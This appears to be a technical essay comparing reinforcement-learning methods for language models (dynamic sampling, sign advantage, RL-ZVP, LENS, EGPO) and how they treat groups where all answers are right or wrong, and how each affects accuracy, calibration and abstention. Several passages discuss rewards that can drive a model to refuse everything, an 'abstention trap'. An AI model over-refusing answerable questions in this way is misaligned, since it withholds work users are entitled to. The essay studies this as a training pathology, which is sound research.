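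A better reward doesn't help if the filter discards the groups it would affect. Under a three-outcome reward, one abstention alongside seven identical wrong answers has an advantage of +2.65, but the filtering rule in *DAPO* discards the group because it contains no right answers. The rule also discards groups that share an answer but state different confidences, even when the reward scores stated confidence. A developer who uses either kind of reward should therefore filter out groups whose rewards are all equal, rather than groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

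If the trainer uses a KL penalty, discarding silent groups also stops the penalty from pulling the model toward the reference model on those groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on these problems with GRPO, the KL penalty dominated the updates. Discarding such groups therefore removes a small influence that helps preserve the reference model's hedges.

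### The same push per response

Che and colleagues prove that discarding silent groups and sampling replacements doesn't change the expected reward gradient per generated response. Let *s* be the share of groups that are silent. Since those groups have a gradient of zero, the expected gradient over all groups is

$$E[g] = (1-s)\,E[g \mid \text{mixed group}]$$

If a share *s* of the groups is silent, the filter makes each update 1/(1 − *s*) times as strong on average as an unfiltered one, but each update also needs 1/(1 − *s*) times as many responses. When half of the groups are silent, both double. Che and colleagues confirmed this by enumerating all possible groups. They also planned to compare the methods on a real model, but almost all of its groups were silent from the start, and dynamic sampling used up its budget at the first step.

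This matters most when a three-outcome reward is driving a model to refuse everything. With dynamic sampling, the model reaches that point in fewer updates, but after roughly the same number of generated responses. Because the trainer applies the KL penalty once per update, the penalty has less effect per response. Che and colleagues conclude that only a different reward or a different way of computing advantages can prevent the collapse.

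Equal expected gradients don't guarantee equal accuracy after a full training run. When Le and colleagues allowed the 8-billion-parameter model the same number of responses with and without dynamic sampling, accuracy was 35.1% with it and 49.9% without, probably because the run with dynamic sampling made fewer updates. Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales gradients, so doubling the gradient doesn't double the step.

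### Does the filter punish errors too much?

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that on hard questions, dynamic sampling amplifies penalties for wrong answers more than rewards for right ones. They prove that it divides the average advantage of right answers by $1-p^{G-1}$ and that of wrong answers by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size. With groups of eight and a 10% success rate, the average advantage barely changes for right answers but becomes 1.92 times as large for wrong ones. At a 90% success rate, the effects are reversed.

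The formulas are correct, but they describe the average advantage per response, not the total push on the model. Consider 100 groups of eight at a 10% success rate. Of about 720 wrong responses, about 344 are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Dropping those groups leaves about 376 wrong responses with the same total advantage, so the average is 1.92 times as large. Each remaining group keeps the advantages GRPO would have assigned, and they still sum to zero. The asymmetry therefore gives no reason to expect more caution on hard questions.

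The proposed remedy, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of correct responses when fewer than half of a group's responses are correct. On seven mathematics benchmarks, it beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about 5 percentage points on average for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. This is good evidence that giving extra weight to rare correct answers improves accuracy, whether or not the explanation is correct. DA3PO could harm calibration, because it also doubles the reinforcement of lucky guesses that sound certain.

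### A fixed reward for being right

The simplest way to use silent groups is to stop comparing responses with their group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* tests the sign advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = 2r_i - 1$$

which is +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one, whatever the rest of the group did. It needs no extra responses.

With the sign advantage (+1 or −1) and groups of four, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.8% on grade-school mathematics over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for normalized group-mean advantages and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the lead was much smaller, at 85.8% to 81.7%. The benefit may also depend on the set-up. When Le and colleagues used advantages of +1 and −1 in silent groups only, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. Neither project compared the sign advantage directly with dynamic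 sampling using equal compute.

Individual updates with the sign advantage push a model toward more certainty when its answers are all right and less when they are all wrong, but these effects largely cancel over many groups.

Suppose a model trained with a correctness-only reward gives one wrong answer 98% of the time and abstains the other 2%. Wrong answers and abstentions both have an advantage of −1. The table shows the push on the logit of the wrong answer relative to abstaining, averaged over the eight responses. A negative value favors abstaining.

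| Group of eight | How often it occurs | Push on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong answers | 85% | −0.020 |
| 7 wrong answers, 1 abstention | 14% | +0.105 |
| 2 or more abstentions | 1% | +0.23 or more |

Weighted by how often each kind of group occurs, the pushes add up to zero. The usual group moves the model slightly toward abstaining, and an occasional group with an abstention moves it back much further. The paper's theorem agrees with this. It shows that the average gradient from all-wrong groups is proportional to

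$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

so these groups help only by making a right answer more likely. If the model has no chance of getting the question right, $\nabla_\theta p$ is zero too.

The same reasoning applies to hedges. If hedged and unhedged versions of an answer are equally likely to be right and earn the same reward, a fixed reference favors neither on average. But it can disturb good behavior. For example, when a model abstains in all eight responses to a question it can't answer, GRPO gives every response zero advantage, while the sign advantage penalizes them all. If the model can never produce a right answer, the average update is still zero, but each update adds noise.

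### Rewarding tokens by their entropy

RL-ZVP, the method that Le and colleagues propose, gives tokens in the same response different advantages. Let $H_t$ be the entropy at position *t*. In a silent group, the token there gets

$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} +\alpha H_t & \text{if all responses are right} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_k - H_t) & \text{if all are wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\max_k H_k$ is the highest entropy anywhere in the response and α is usually 0.1. Mixed groups keep their GRPO advantages. High-entropy positions are often where the reasoning could branch, so the method reinforces those choices most in right responses and penalizes them least in wrong ones. If the highest entropy in a response is 2 nats, the advantages are as follows.

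| Entropy at the token | All-right group | All-wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (a 99/1 split) | +0.006 | −0.194 |
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0 |

RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for the smaller model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the larger one, using no more responses than GRPO. Silent groups made up between 30% and 99% of each batch, so learning from them could make a large difference. In tests with the smaller model on three benchmarks, removing the signal from either all-right or all-wrong groups erased about two points of RL-ZVP's three-point gain over GRPO.

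The gain depends on tuning α carefully. On the same three benchmarks, RL-ZVP did no better than GRPO when α was 0.05 or 0.3. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested the method on two small Qwen3.5 models and found gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points on language, image and video tasks. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) nonetheless describes using RL-ZVP to train a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, where it handled the roughly 5% of groups that were still silent after other measures.

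Entropy fell steadily while accuracy rose. For the larger model, entropy dropped sharply and then leveled off after about 300 updates. Le and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence in the model's reasoning. But lower entropy alone doesn't show that confidence now better predicts which answers are right.

The effect on stated confidence is harder to predict. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, the entropy at that position is low, so the number gets a large penalty in all-wrong groups and almost no reinforcement in all-right ones. This penalty probably doesn't correct overconfidence, because the entropy is the same whether the model then writes "95%" or "60%", and both numbers get nearly the same advantage. On a question the model always gets wrong, training should therefore shift almost no probability from one number to the other on average, as with the sign advantage.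 Nobody appears to have tested this.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) objects that high entropy doesn't mean a token is correct. Its alternative, CPO, weights tokens by a measure of disagreement meant to track whether each token is correct. When the researchers trained only on silent groups, CPO outperformed RL-ZVP by an average of 3.2%. Crediting individual reasoning steps more accurately could help a model avoid an error, but this comparison too measured only task performance.

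### Penalizing confident errors more

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain et al., 2025) introduces LENS, a method that penalizes wrong responses more heavily when the model gave them higher probability. The penalty comes from treating the model as a predictor of which answers are right and finding the update that would best fit the grades.

For a wrong response in an all-wrong group, the reward is

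$$\tilde{r}_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar{\pi}_i}{D-\bar{\pi}_i}, \qquad D = 2\max_j \bar{\pi}_j$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which keeps long responses from looking improbable just because of their length. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and gives these groups a quarter of the weight of mixed ones. Groups with only right responses stay silent because each response still earns 1.

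Suppose seven of eight wrong responses have a mean token probability of 0.9 and the eighth has 0.6. The seven each get a reward of −0.125 and the eighth gets −0.0625. After centering, their advantages are −0.008 and +0.055, before being reduced to a quarter. These are much smaller than the +2.65 that a single right response would get in a mixed group. If all eight had the same mean token probability, their advantages would be zero, so a group that consistently makes the same error can still be silent under LENS.

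When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with GRPO in groups of 16, every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early on and about 35% at the end. LENS raised the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 54.1% to 56.6%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 67.1% to 68.6%, averaged over two runs. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, by 2.6 percentage points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. This suggests that the responses remained varied and that LENS didn't just make one solution more likely.

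Feng, Jain and colleagues argue that penalizing confident errors is essential for a well-calibrated policy, but their main results measure only accuracy and success in repeated attempts. In an all-wrong group, LENS should lower the probability of the dominant error and raise that of less likely responses. These could be abstentions or hedges, but they could equally be other wrong answers, because the formula has no term for expressions of doubt.

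The effect of LENS on abstention also depends on the length of the response. Suppose a model answers with a four-token "I don't know" whose first token has a probability of 0.02 and whose other tokens are nearly certain. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is only about 0.38, so LENS would favor this response over a wrong answer with a mean of 0.9. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the same 2% choice would lower the mean by just 0.4%. LENS might therefore encourage abstention in models that answer briefly, but it would have little effect on a decision to abstain at the end of a long response.

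Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, point out that a correctness-only reward scores hesitant and confident solutions the same way. Their method, EGPO, estimates each response's uncertainty from its token probabilities and adjusts training according to whether that uncertainty fits the outcome. This preserves correct reasoning, restrains overconfident failures, and recovers a training signal from silent groups without changing the grader or the reward. The paper reports consistent gains in reasoning performance on several benchmarks. Judging from its design, EGPO should lower the probability of the most confident errors in all-wrong groups, much as LENS does, and leave confidence mostly intact in all-right groups.

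### How the methods compare

| Method | Signal from all-right groups | Signal from all-wrong groups | Were calibration or abstention in the main results? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | none, discarded | none, discarded | no, accuracy | more responses, three to five times as many in one comparison |
| Sign advantage | +1 for every response | −1 for every response | no, accuracy | no extra responses |
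| RL-ZVP | positive, larger at high-entropy tokens | negative, larger at low-entropy tokens | no, accuracy and entropy | no extra responses |
| LENS | none | favors less probable responses | no, accuracy and success in repeated attempts | negligible |
| EGPO | preserves correct reasoning | restrains confident errors | headline gains are in reasoning performance | uncertainty estimate adds no overhead |

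LENS and EGPO are the most relevant to overconfidence, but both use token probabilities, which a reader doesn't see. A model could become less likely to repeat an error and still state it without hedging when it does. KARL's reward for abstaining in all-wrong groups acts on the text itself, so it can affect expressed uncertainty more directly.

A fixed reference could also become useful when combined with a three-outcome reward. In the earlier example, the model gives a wrong answer 98% of the time and abstains otherwise. If wrong answers have an advantage of −1 and abstentions 0, with no group mean subtracted, even a group of eight identical wrong answers pushes the model toward abstaining, by 0.020. A group with seven wrong answers and one abstention pushes it the same way by 0.0175, so the pushes no longer cancel.

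On average, this push is slightly larger than the one from subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It is also small and steady, whereas with group-mean training 85% of these groups produce no push and the rest produce a large one. The push still shrinks as abstentions become rarer, to about 0.001 when the model gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The combination would also have the abstention trap, because it rewards refusing whenever most attempts are wrong. None of these papers tested the combination.
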